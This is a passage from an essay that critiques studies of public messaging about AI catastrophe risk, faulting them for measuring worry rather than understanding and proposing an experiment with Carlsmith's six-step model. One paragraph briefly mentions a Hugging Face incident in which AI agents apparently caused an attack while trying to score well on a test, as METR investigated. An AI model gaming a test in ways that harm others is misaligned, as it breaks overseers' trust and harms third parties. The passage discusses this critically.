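These studies measured how worried people were, what probability they gave, which message they preferred or what policy they supported. None reports checking whether participants could explain the argument they had just read. AI Impacts asked people whether they understood the argument, but people can mistakenly believe they do.

Raising concern is an improvement only if people were too unconcerned before, and nobody knows the right level of concern about AI catastrophe. A doctor who persuades more patients to fear smoking can cite the death rates, but Soares has no similar evidence that 57% is a better estimate than 50%. One commenter on Ward's study similarly wrote that concern is a poor target unless people also understand something true about the world.

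Some advice in this literature works against understanding. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harm, "regardless of how common they may be", because people judge how often something happens by how easily they can recall an example. They mention that this can make a rare tragedy seem common. A campaigner could tell the same story and add how rare such cases are, but none of these studies tested whether the story would still move people.

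Their broader strategy is easier to defend. They propose to campaign on jobs and children to win independent audits and safety tests, which would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Audits may be worth having for both reasons, so supporters needn't be deceived, and they state their purpose openly in the paper. But the public would learn nothing about catastrophic risk from the campaign. Like Narayanan and Kapoor's rule, the strategy wouldn't help with drastic measures such as halting the training of new models.

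The Hugging Face story could inform people as well as alarm them. Engagious recommends a script that goes on from the attack to AI "all-by-itself posing a threat to humans", a much larger claim. A researcher could find out what listeners had learned by asking them what the agents were trying to do. If most answered that the agents were trying to take over, rather than to get a good score on a test, the story would have persuaded them of something that METR's investigation did not find.

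No study described here showed participants a formal model of AI catastrophe with its assumptions and range of uncertainty. The first AI Impacts round came closest, with arguments that had numbered steps and listed objections but no calculation. Findings from the experiments on error ranges for unemployment and COVID-19 deaths may not apply to Carlsmith's model, because those ranges came from data and his inputs are judgments.

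Carlsmith's six steps would suit such an experiment. One group could read them with his estimate of 40% for the third step, that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that people would still want to use. Another group could read the same text with 10% instead. The total risk implied is about 5.1% in the first version and 1.3% in the second. The researchers would leave out these totals so that readers couldn't copy them, then ask what total the text implied and, separately, what the reader believed. Readers who had followed the reasoning would say the text implied a lower total if they had read the 10% version, even if they rejected all six estimates, while readers who had only become frightened would give about the same answer whichever version they had read.
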